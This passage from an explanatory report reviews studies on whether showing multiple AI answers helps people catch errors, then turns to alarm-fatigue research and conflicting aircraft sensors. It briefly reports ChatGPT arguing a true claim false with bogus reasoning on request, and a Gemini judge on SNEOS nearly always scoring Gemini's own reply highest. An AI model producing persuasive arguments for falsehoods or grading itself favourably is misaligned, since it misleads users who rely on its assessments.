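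Some participants said that conflict between the passages made them stop and think. The scores only partly support this. When the passages conflicted, participants scored better on the question about the main answer and on one about a detail that depended on it, but not on one about a detail that was the same in every passage. If they had read everything more carefully, they might have done better on that question too.

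The researchers also counted how often people who had disagreed with the AI's majority answer switched to it.

| What people read | Switched when the AI's majority was right | Switched when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One passage | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two or three passages that agreed | 25 of 26 (96%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Three passages, one dissenting | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

A dissenting passage lowered both rates by about 25 percentage points. It made people more doubtful, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and d′ is close to zero in both cases. An equal drop in both rates improves accuracy only if people are usually right when they disagree with the AI.

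The counts are very small, especially for wrong answers. If a dissenting passage made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the right-hand column would occur by chance about 17% of the time, and a gap as large as the one in the middle column about 2% of the time. The evidence that dissent kept people from switching to a right answer is therefore stronger than the evidence that it protected them from a wrong one.

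The table also leaves out everyone who read two conflicting passages, because neither passage is in the majority. Yet Lee and colleagues recommend showing two answers when a model is right less than about 90% of the time, and one when it is right more often. They base this partly on a simulation that resampled their participants to imitate models of different accuracy. Comprehension was higher with two passages than with one at every accuracy level they tried, and lower with three. But all the resampled participants had answered the same question about Nobel prizes, so the 90% cut-off may not suit other questions.

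People can also take conflicting answers as a good sign. Swoopes and colleagues had 19 people, nearly all graduate students, look at one GPT-4 reply to a question and at sets of ten replies. They found no significant differences between the two in workload, trust or how human the model seemed, but a study this small could have missed even a fairly large effect. In interviews, some participants said that matching replies made the model seem reliable. One said that varied replies made it seem knowledgeable because it was offering more facts, "whether some of the facts are true or not".

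### Asking again, and contradictions within one reply

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to answer three questions each. Its first reply was wrong in 13 cases, and in 9 of those the person ended up agreeing with the wrong answer. Participants then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong.

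The second attempt changed only 3 of 47 final answers, all from wrong to right. In two of those cases, ChatGPT had also switched to the right answer. People became more confident in 19 cases and less confident in 8, and one reason they gave for greater confidence was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer. Repetition can therefore make people more confident without making them more accurate, although the study was too small to establish how often that happens.

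In a larger experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each, and showed them one reply to each question from an assistant called "Theta". Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether a reply included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
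|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or links, people followed wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. Links without explanations raised agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, even though people opened a link in only about a quarter of cases. Averaged over right and wrong answers, people's accuracy was 44.5% with the answer alone, 47.7% with an explanation and 52.6% with links.

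Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People followed these contradictory replies 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong replies with a consistent explanation and about 73% for wrong replies with no explanation.

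These contradictions were within a single reply rather than between replies, and readers could use them to find the right answer. A reader who divided 213 by 430 would see that the true share is about half. Two replies that name different countries give the reader no similar way to work out the answer. Even with the figures in front of them, about seven in ten people accepted the wrong answer.

The researchers did not create the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways. None of the right answers came with a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also make people reject right answers. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), a later study that also used Theta, found that consistency did not affect people's accuracy but did affect every secondary measure of reliance, including how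 they rated the justification.

Several of GPT-4's wrong replies to the puzzle about brothers also contradict themselves. One begins by saying that Keira has an elder brother but concludes that Clarissa does. A user who chose the most common answer in the opening lines of the ten replies would have picked the wrong woman. Reading that contradictory reply to the end would have given the user reason to doubt it.

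### Arguments for rival answers

When two replies conflict, the software could also argue for each, giving the user more to judge than the number of votes. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with arguments written by people. Fourteen hired writers read stories, mostly science fiction of about 5,000 words. For each question about a story, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, and both chose supporting quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their side.

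The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question, far too little time to read the story. For each question, they received the story alone, the story with the quotations, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments. Judges were most accurate with the quotations but no arguments, and least accurate with only the story. Adding the arguments brought no clear benefit. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the judges who replied said they mistrusted the arguments, which was reasonable because one argument in each pair defended a wrong answer.

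Parrish and colleagues thought the arguments might have failed because neither writer answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about equally well with and without the debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges did become more accurate as training improved the debaters, but those judges were language models, which don't get tired or skim as people can.

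In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people each judged whether 20 claims were true. Half of the claims were true, and all came from a collection written to fool readers. One group had no help, a second read ten passages from Wikipedia, and a third read ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation. A fourth read two explanations written by GPT-3.5 side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The fifth read both the Wikipedia passages and ChatGPT's verdict with its explanation.

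| Share of claims judged correctly | All claims | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation, with verdict | 74% | 87% | 35% |

People took about one minute per claim with the single explanation, compared with two and a half with the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than with no help. Showing explanations for both sides significantly reduced this over-reliance, but people were no more accurate than those who read the passages.

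The over-reliance may have fallen because people who saw both explanations did not see which answer ChatGPT favoured, not because they read a second argument. The earlier battlefield experiment suggests that this could matter a lot, since unranked information did less harm than a recommendation when the software was wrong. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to show both arguments with and without ChatGPT's verdict.

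One of Si and colleagues' examples shows why giving users an argument for each side may not help them much. The claim, which is true, was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. When asked to argue that the claim was false, ChatGPT cited proposals for future missions as proof of a second visit, and said that having 14 moons contradicts having more than 13. If a model will argue for any answer on request, its arguing for one is no evidence that the answer is right. The user has to judge the quality of the argument, and most bad arguments are harder to spot than this one.

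More recent work also supports showing people the source text. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people who checked AI answers against retrieved passages judged them faster than people with the full document, and about as accurately. Language model explanations made people's judgments less accurate, and people may rely even more on long answers.

### What experiments with newer models have tested

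Programmers are a natural group to study because coding assistants frequently offer them suggestions and many of the errors are easy to confirm. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) describes a tool for students that uses Gemini 3 to suggest one line of code at a time. The tool occasionally makes a suggestion that deliberately doesn't fit what the student is trying to do, to see who accepts it. This tests error detection directly, but students see only one suggestion at a time, so it can't show whether a second would help.

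*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) uses 66,329 interactions at a large technology company to measure which suggestions developers accepted, not which were correct. The researchers used the data to build software that hides suggestions a developer would probably reject. This should reduce interruptions, but the software would still show incorrect suggestions that developers tend to accept.

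*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people notice false answers from AI. People tended to rely less on wrong answers when there were sources or noticeable inconsistencies, while general warnings that the AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. None of the 18 studies described in the review's table had people compare several models' answers side by side.

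Two experiments described earlier, by Xu and colleagues and by Gor and colleagues, come closer to testing this, but neither had a group that saw only one AI answer. Tsuchiya and Baba compared one adviser with several, but the advisers were not language models. Some participants said they felt they had to go along when a majority formed. When the advisers were made to sound more human, participants found them more useful on some tasks and did not, on average, feel more of this pressure.

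Nobody seems to have published an experiment yet that randomly gives people one answer or several from current AI assistants and counts the errors they catch. Better models make fewer errors, which could change the results in either direction. A conflict between two of their answers may deserve more attention, but users who seldom see a mistake have less reason to read the second answer.

### Products that show several models' answers

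Companies already offer products that show several answers, without waiting for such an experiment. In the early 2020s, Google's Bard chatbot could show three versions of a reply, all from one model. Newer products compare different companies' models. In Perplexity's Model Council, several models answer the same query in one window, according to the trade publication CIOL. Thomson Reuters reports that Perplexity launched it in February. The North Carolina Bar Association has reviewed SNEOS, a service that shows replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini side by side. *The Star Chamber*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, presents a tool for programmers that has several models review the same code, on the grounds that each finds different problems.

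Microsoft offers a similar feature, Council, in Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that writes long reports. According to Microsoft's launch post, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic each write a complete report on the user's question. A third "judge" model then summarises where the reports agree, where they differ and what each adds. Council is available only to customers in an early-access programme.

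The summary can help users find an important difference between two long reports that may also differ in dozens of harmless ways. But a hurried user can read it instead of the reports. If the judge misses a conflict, or accepts an error that both reports share, the user is again relying on one model's answer. A judge may also be biased towards particular models. On SNEOS, Gemini compares the three replies and scores them, and the bar association's reviewer found that it almost always gave Gemini's reply the highest score.

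Microsoft's help page for Council says users can compare the reports and choose between them "with higher confidence". Neither that page nor the launch post gives figures on whether people who use Council make fewer mistakes, or even prefer it. No other maker of such a feature appears to have published data on users' accuracy either.

The launch post does give figures for a different feature, Critique, in which one model drafts a report and another checks its sources and claims before the user sees anything. On a benchmark of 100 research tasks graded by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Critique scored 2.58 points higher for factual accuracy than Researcher did with a single model. Users see one report, without the models' disagreements. Microsoft made Critique the default and left Council as an option.

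## Whether warnings of disagreement lose their force

Someone who uses a feature like Council every working day will see its models disagree repeatedly, often over things that turn out not to matter. After a few months they may stop reading the disagreements. Most experiments on candidate answers last under an hour, so they can't show whether this happens.

For decades, researchers have studied how alarms lose their force. In the cry-wolf effect, people stop acting on true warnings because earlier ones were false. Alarm fatigue is broader and includes slower or rarer responses after many false or unimportant alarms. Showing conflicting answers is like sounding an alarm because it signals a possible error, often falsely. But none of the alarm studies described here tested candidate answers, so applying their results to doctors who see several answers on a screen is an inference.

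### Why most conflicts can be false alarms

Suppose the doctor's program is wrong in 5% of cases. A second program disagrees with it in 60% of those cases, and in 10% of the cases where the first program is right. (The numbers are invented.)

| In 1,000 cases | Second program disagrees | Second program agrees |
|---|---|---|
| First program wrong | 30 | 20 |
| First program right | 95 | 855 |

The second program is six times as likely to dispute a wrong answer as a right one, yet only 30 of the 125 conflicts, or 24%, mark an error. Right answers are so common that disputing even a tenth of them produces more conflicts than disputing most of the wrong ones. If p is the first program's accuracy, x the share of its wrong answers that the second program disputes and y the share of its right answers that it disputes, then

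share of conflicts that mark an error = (1 − p)x / [(1 − p)x + py]

Alarm researchers call this share the positive predictive value. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) points out that this value is often low even for very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds.

Better software makes the problem worse. If the second program goes on disputing 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the figures change like this:

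| First program's error rate | Conflicts in 1,000 cases | Conflicts that mark an error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 60% |
| 5% | 125 | 24% |
| 1% | 105 | 6% |

When the first program errs in 1% of cases rather than 20%, the doctor sees about half as many conflicts, but nearly all of them are false alarms. At a 5% error rate, half the conflicts would mark real errors only if the second program disputed no more than about 3% of the first program's right answers.

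Warnings of conflict can be useful even if most are false alarms. In the example, a conflict raises the chance of an error from 5% to 24%, while agreement lowers it to about 2%. Under the threshold rule for equally harmful mistakes, a doctor who knows only that the program is 95% accurate should reject its answer when the findings are at least 19 times as likely if the answer is wrong as if it is right. After a conflict, they need to be only about 3 times as likely. So the doctor shouldn't switch answers because of the conflict alone, but has good reason to look at the patient again. If a second look takes a minute and always reveals an error when there is one, the doctor spends about four minutes for each error found, which is worthwhile if the error might be a missed blood clot.

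### How people respond after false alarms

*Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) describes experiments in which people received warnings of an electric shock. Breznitz was studying how a false alarm weakens people's response to the next threat, both in their fear and in what they do to protect themselves. In one version, people received three warnings before the shock and had three minutes to act. Most of those who protected themselves did so immediately after the first warning. Breznitz suspected that the timing of this decision was the key to how fear and protective behaviour are related.

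If users of decision software also decide immediately whether to respond to a warning, stronger evidence further down the screen may come too late to affect their decision. But unlike waiting for a shock, seeing two programs disagree usually isn't frightening, so the experiments on fear may have little relevance to doctors.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of their participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a habit known as probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none of them.

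Suppose the doctor does the same with the 125 conflicts, rechecking a random 24% of them. Only about 7 of those 30 rechecks would concern real errors, and the other 23 errors that the second program disputed would go unexamined. Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a 24% chance of an error justifies spending a minute on a recheck, the doctor should recheck every conflict, and otherwise none. The all-or-none minority were following the better rule, although some of them may have chosen all when none was better, or the reverse.

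Matching does less damage when people can tell which alarms are likely to be true. A doctor who rechecks only 30 conflicts could still find most of the errors by choosing conflicts in which the second program's diagnosis fits the patient well.

### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

An alarm also gives information when it is silent. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system, using the example of a light that warns a pilot of carburettor ice, which can stop the engine. Compliance means acting when the warning comes on. Reliance, as the term is used in alarm research, means assuming all is well while it stays off.

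Compliance, or how readily the pilot acts when the light comes on, should depend on how often the light is right when it is on. Reliance, or how far the pilot relaxes while the light is off, should depend on how often there is really no ice then. False alarms should therefore weaken compliance, and missed problems should weaken reliance (alarm research). Similarly, a perfectly logical doctor using the two diagnostic programs would treat conflicts between them with some scepticism, because 76% are false alarms, but would still be reassured by agreement, because the first program is then right about 98% of the time.

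Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people's compliance with an alarm is independent of their reliance on it. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In 40 of the 80 trials, a failure sent the gauge out of its safe range and the student had to press a key. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. A fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

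| Alarm | Ability to detect failures (d′) | Time to report a failure | Time to respond to a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds | – |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds | 0.41 seconds |
| Many misses | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds | 0.37 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds | 1.69 seconds |

Misses had the effect Meyer's analysis predicts. Students whose alarm missed failures responded to it as fast as students with a perfect alarm, because they knew it was right whenever it sounded. But they had to keep watching the gauge, and they did worse at the joystick task than the perfect-alarm group.

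False alarms did more damage. Students whose alarm sometimes sounded falsely took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with a perfect one, probably because they checked the gauge first. They were also significantly worse at detecting failures than students with no alarm. A display that often shows conflicts, most of them false, could similarly leave a doctor worse off than a screen with one answer. However, the students' alarm was right 56% of the times it sounded, more than twice as often as the conflicts in the example.

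More surprisingly, these students steered badly even before any alarm had sounded. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for the group with misses and no more than 131 for the groups with a perfect alarm or none. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until it sounded. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms weaken reliance, which in alarm research means trusting that all is well while the alarm is silent, as well as compliance. One explanation they offer is that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to distrust the whole system.

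A simpler explanation is that this group looked at the gauge in advance because they heard an alarm in 72 of the 80 trials and knew they would almost certainly have to read it within seconds. Dixon and colleagues also consider this possibility, but point out that any early looking did not make the students faster. The groups were small too, with eight people in each before the researchers dropped one person for very poor tracking, and the difference in steering between the false-alarm and miss groups could be due to chance.

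A later experiment avoided some of these problems. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), had 60 students look at blurred grids of digits for two seconds and decide whether each contained a 3. Before most grids, a red cue meant that the system had detected a 3 and a green cue meant that it had not. The researchers measured each response by how far the cue moved a student's threshold c from its position when there was no cue:

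compliance = c without a cue − c after a red cue

reliance (alarm research) = c after a green cue − c without a cue

A value of zero means that the cue had no effect on the student's readiness to report a 3.

In two of the groups, the green cue was right 90% of the time, while the red cue was right 95% of the time in one group and 75% in the other. Students with the more accurate red cue also trusted the green one, but students with the less accurate red cue gave the green one no weight, although it was just as accurate for them. When the researchers instead varied the accuracy of the green cue between 75% and 95%, compliance with the red cue did not change significantly.

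Every trial with the system had a visible cue, and students learned after each trial whether they had been right. This weakens the argument that false alarms spread distrust only because people notice them more easily than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear a miss more than a false alarm, so that any sign of unreliability makes them stop trusting an all-clear.

If the same happens with candidate answers, a second program that raises many false conflicts will also stop reassuring the doctor when it agrees with the first. The doctor might recheck those cases or ignore the second program altogether. Students in all four groups lost accuracy by distrusting the system. Those with the least accurate cues had a d′ of about 1.6 and 1.5 in the two blocks with cues, but would have scored 1.9 by obeying the cues.

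Alarm research distinguishes compliance, which is acting on a warning, from reliance, which is assuming all is well when there is no warning. With AI advice, people showed compliance without reliance in Lu and colleagues' film-review experiments, and reliance without compliance in Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment. Each person saw few cases, so neither result shows how people behave once they know how often the warnings are false.

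### Controllers who did not stop listening

Air traffic controllers see a conflict alert on their displays when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined aircraft tracks around 495 real-world alerts and found that 45% were false. The false alert rate ranged from 28% to 58% between centres.

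Controllers at the centres with the most false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that they ignored more true alerts or responded later. Either would have suggested that false alerts had made them stop heeding the warnings. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, reports that aircraft did not lose their required separation more often where false alerts were more common.

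This is the best evidence here against the idea that people inevitably ignore warnings that are often false. The controllers seem to have told true alerts from false ones, probably because they were already following the aircraft and could compare each alert with what they knew. A doctor who has examined the patient carefully can make a similar comparison, but someone who has asked an AI assistant about an unfamiliar subject lacks the knowledge to do so.

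Even the controllers were less inclined to act on alerts when the paths of two aircraft were hard to visualise. They depended more on the system to warn them in those cases, which are also the ones where a warning would help most.

The study also compared only five facilities, which may have differed in traffic, staffing and training as well as in false alerts. Even at the centre with the highest rate of false alerts, 42% of alerts were true, compared with 24% of conflicts in the example. The result therefore doesn't show that controllers, or doctors, would keep responding if three warnings in four were false.

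Other systems have higher rates of false or unnecessary alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route centres and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low were nuisances. They based the estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded, so the figures can't show whether controllers were ignoring alerts that mattered. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes a system in West Africa that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months. That is about one a day, so controllers had plenty of time to deal with each. But experts classified 313 of the alerts as false, so a controller who ignored them all would have been wrong only twice.

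### Too many alarms at once

In a refinery or power station, true alarms can also fail because there are too many to read. The official investigation of the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 found that the two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before it, or about one every two and a half seconds. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also lists as causes displays that gave no overview of the process and a control valve that was shut when the system showed it as open, so fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion.

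Operators can also get used to alarms long before an emergency. *Alarm handling*, a briefing note by HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in September 1998. Investigators found that its operators routinely ignored alarms, which came 300 to 400 times a day, or only two or three times every ten minutes. There were 8,500 alarms during one incident.

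Two documents set out how many alarms an operator should have to handle. EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and ISA-18.2 is an American standard. The Institution of Chemical Engineers combines their figures in the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021):

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
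| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five. The target of one alarm per ten minutes is based on an operator needing about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. The guidance also recommends giving about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, since operators can't prioritise everything. These figures come from the 2016 version of ISA-18.2 and the third edition of EEMUA 191, whose fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, came out in 2024.

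Many plants have missed the targets. Honeywell's *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) reports that about a third of 37 operator consoles averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes in normal operation, and about a quarter averaged one or two. Keeping to ten alarms or fewer in the first ten minutes after a major upset was harder.

The targets may be stricter than necessary. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes two experiments at Louisiana State University. Students using a pipeline simulator responded equally fast to one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes, but slowed down at 20. Refinery operators and pipeline controllers then handled an hour of alarms at higher rates, taking about 19 seconds per alarm at 15 alarms in ten minutes and almost 26 seconds at 30, when a queue began to form. At 20 alarms in ten minutes, they were about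 twice as fast as the students.

These experiments measured how many alarms people can handle when they have little else to do. They did not test whether people keep believing alarms after months of false ones. The Australian plant's normal alarm rate was well below the rate the professionals handled for an hour, but its operators had come to ignore the alarms.

For most uses of candidate answers, the number of conflicts matters less than how many of them are false. At the rates in the example, a doctor who sees 24 patients a day would see about three conflicts. But some work involves many small decisions. The veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study checked 33 findings per X-ray in about two and a half minutes. If a second program disputed 12.5% of the first one's answers, they would face about four conflicts per X-ray and 16 in ten minutes, which would count as an alarm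 flood in a control room. The comparison is rough because a conflict over one finding may take only seconds to resolve.

### Alarms that state how likely a problem is

Instead of being either on or off, a graded alarm tells people how likely a problem is, for example by showing yellow for "possible" and red for "likely". Suppose that the second program could label each of its 125 disagreements as strong or weak. (These numbers are also invented.)

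| Conflict | Marks an error | False alarm | Share that mark an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 15 | 57% |
| Weak | 10 | 80 | 11% |

A doctor who rechecks cases at rates that match these percentages will still make about 30 rechecks, but will examine about 13 of the errors instead of 7. A doctor who rechecks every strong conflict and no weak ones will make 35 rechecks and examine 20 errors. The drawback is that the 10 errors in cases with weak conflicts are easier to ignore than they would be with a plain alarm.

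In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alarms, which used colour or synthetic speech to indicate how likely a problem was. Participants had to follow a moving target while judging whether four numbers indicated a problem. The researchers concluded that such alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks and do not necessarily demand more of it.

In 2014, Wiczorek and Manzey compared graded alarms with on-off alarms while people also did a second task. People with graded alarms trusted the system more, complied with its alarms more and performed better on both tasks. Some participants could check the data behind an alarm before responding. Having this option improved their decisions with either kind of alarm, but with on-off alarms it made them worse at the second task. Performance was best when people had graded alarms and could check the data.

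Graded alarms don't always help. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, varied the threshold and the number of levels of a cockpit alert about nearby aircraft. Compliance fell as false alerts became more common, and a three-level alert had no advantage over a two-level one. The extra level may have added too little to what pilots could already see on the traffic display.

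Decision software could show how strong a disagreement is by giving each candidate answer's probability or by varying the number of candidates in a prediction set. Showing probabilities helped people classify skin lesions but did not clearly help them with law school questions. Neither method can warn users when both programs confidently make the same mistake, because the programs don't disagree.

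### From alarms to candidate answers

The base-rate arithmetic applies unchanged to candidate answers, because it depends only on how often the answers conflict and how often the software is wrong. It is less certain that people react to candidate answers as they do to alarms, because a candidate answer gives more specific information. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the alarm was a synthetic voice that said "one", so students knew to look at the gauge but not what they would find. A doctor who sees "pulmonary embolism" learns what else might be wrong and what to check, such as whether a leg is swollen.

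Seeing the alternative answer could protect users from the cry-wolf effect. If the second program suggests a tropical disease in a patient who has never travelled, the doctor can quickly dismiss that disagreement and still take the next one seriously. The air traffic controllers seem to have done roughly this. But it requires users to judge the alternatives on their merits, which the hurried participants in Lu and colleagues' study did not do.

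Users can also learn to ignore some suggestions but not others. If a program suggests an embolism for every patient with chest pain, the doctor may start to ignore that diagnosis while still taking suggestions of heart failure seriously. An average rate such as 24% would hide this difference. Designers would have to measure the share of true conflicts for each diagnosis, as engineers do when they look for the few alarms that sound most often.

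A fixed list of three candidates appears for every patient, so unlike a second opinion, its presence gives no warning. A prediction set is more like an alarm because its length varies, and users may come to treat a single answer as a sign that nothing is wrong. Two long reports from an assistant such as Council will nearly always differ somewhere, so a summary that lists every difference would have the same problem as the fixed list. Alarm guidance recommends reserving alarms for problems that require the operator to act. Similarly, a summary could mention only differences that would change what the reader does.

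Operators also get better feedback than doctors. An operator usually finds out soon whether an alarm was false, but a doctor who dismisses an embolism may never learn that the patient had one, and will remember the conflict as a false alarm. If the doctor in the example discovers only half of the 30 errors, the conflicts will seem justified 12% of the time instead of 24%. A doctor who therefore rechecked only 12% of the conflicts would make 15 rechecks and examine about 4 of the errors. Software could correct this impression by later reporting which conflicts were justified, provided that somebody recorded the final diagnosis.

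Finally, a refinery operator can't easily avoid hearing an alarm, but the user of decision software can often leave the alternative answers unopened. The junior doctors who rarely looked at Isabel's advice may have lost patience with false suggestions or never formed the habit of looking. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the same users for months and record how often they examine a conflict in the first week and in the twentieth.

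## What pilots and operators do when readings conflict

Aircraft and power stations carry duplicate instruments so that the crew will notice if one fails. When their readings conflict, the crew often has very little time. A doctor can choose not to open a second diagnosis, but a pilot whose airspeed indicators disagree has to work out which one is wrong while still flying the plane. Investigators have reconstructed some of these conflicts almost second by second.

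### How two sensors can outvote the right one

A single sensor can fail without anyone noticing if its reading still looks plausible. With two sensors, differing readings show that one is wrong, but not which one. With three, a computer can discard the reading that disagrees with the other two.

Suppose that each sensor has a chance q of 1 in 1,000 of failing during a flight, and that the failures are independent. (The numbers are invented.) Two sensors will then disagree on about 2,000 flights in a million, and the crew has to resolve each case. With three sensors, the vote can go wrong only if at least two fail, which has a probability of

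3q² − 2q³

or about 3 flights in a million. But if ice also disables two sensors at once on 10 flights in a million, the total rises to 13, and the ice accounts for more than three-quarters of it. As with AI advisers that share errors, agreement means less when one cause can mislead both.

The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, explains how the vote works on the Airbus A321. Three vane sensors measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, or loses lift. The flight computers average the three readings and reject any sensor whose reading is too far from the average. They then use only sensors 1 and 2 in later calculations, unless they have rejected one of those two.

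Suppose sensors 1 and 2 freeze at 4.5 degrees while sensor 3 correctly shows 1.5. The average is 3.5, so the working sensor is 2 degrees away from it and the frozen ones are only 1 degree away. Whenever two readings match, the third is twice as far from the average, so the computers will reject the working sensor first.

This kind of shared fault contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320, from the same family of aircraft, near Perpignan, France, in November 2008, which killed all seven people on board. The French investigator, the BEA, published the official report, *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010), and Albright (2016) reproduces its findings. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed the plane without covering its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into sensors 1 and 2 and froze during the flight, fixing both at about 4 degrees, a normal angle for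 cruising. The plane's monitoring system gave no warning because the two sensors had stuck at almost the same time and angle.

The crew were checking the plane before its return to the owner, including the system that should stop a pilot from flying so slowly that the plane stalls. The captain slowed down and waited for the system to activate, but it never did because it depended on the frozen sensors. The minimum speeds on the pilots' displays were too low for the same reason. Sensor 3 was still working and set off the stall warning at 99 knots, about 2,900 feet above the sea, 62 seconds before the recordings end.

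The crew did not notice a sign of the fault, the message "CHECK GW", for gross weight, on a cockpit screen. It appeared because the plane's computers estimate its weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from the takeoff weight minus the fuel burned, and the two results differed. Unlike another vane, the fuel calculation could not freeze along with the sensors.

The sensors were only part of the cause. Airbus's manual specified 14,000 feet for this check, but the crew improvised it at about 3,000. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts that neither the captain nor the co-pilot had specific training for such flights, and that a third pilot, who was there to record the results, had never performed one. As the plane slowed, its automatic trim moved the horizontal tail surface fully towards nose-up. When the captain applied full power to escape the stall, the nose rose and he could not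 push it down again. Nobody responded to a message to adjust the trim by hand.

Six years later, two sensors froze in the same way on an A321 carrying 109 people, and the plane landed safely. Near 31,000 feet, the stall protection activated when it wasn't needed and pushed the nose down, and the plane was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The captain levelled off at 27,000 feet, but had to keep pulling back on the stick to stay there. The handbook had no procedure for this, and a fault message listed sensor 3, the one that worked.

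The crew sent text messages to technicians on the ground, who suggested checking the angles and, if necessary, switching off the unit connected to sensor 3, but that changed nothing. After studying the three readings, the technicians suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. The crew switched off the unit for sensor 2, which disabled the protection and solved the problem about 55 minutes after it began.

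About a month later, Airbus told pilots to switch off any two of the three units if this happened again, so crews no longer have to work out which sensors have failed. A separate rule published by the US Department of Transportation requires these planes to have computers or software that can better detect several blocked sensors.

### Inconsistent airspeeds on Air France 447

The Airbus A330 measures its airspeed with three probes that face into the air. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the probes of an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The backup display showed a similar fall moments later. Within 11 seconds, one of the two co-pilots at the controls said they had lost the speeds. The captain was resting outside the cockpit.

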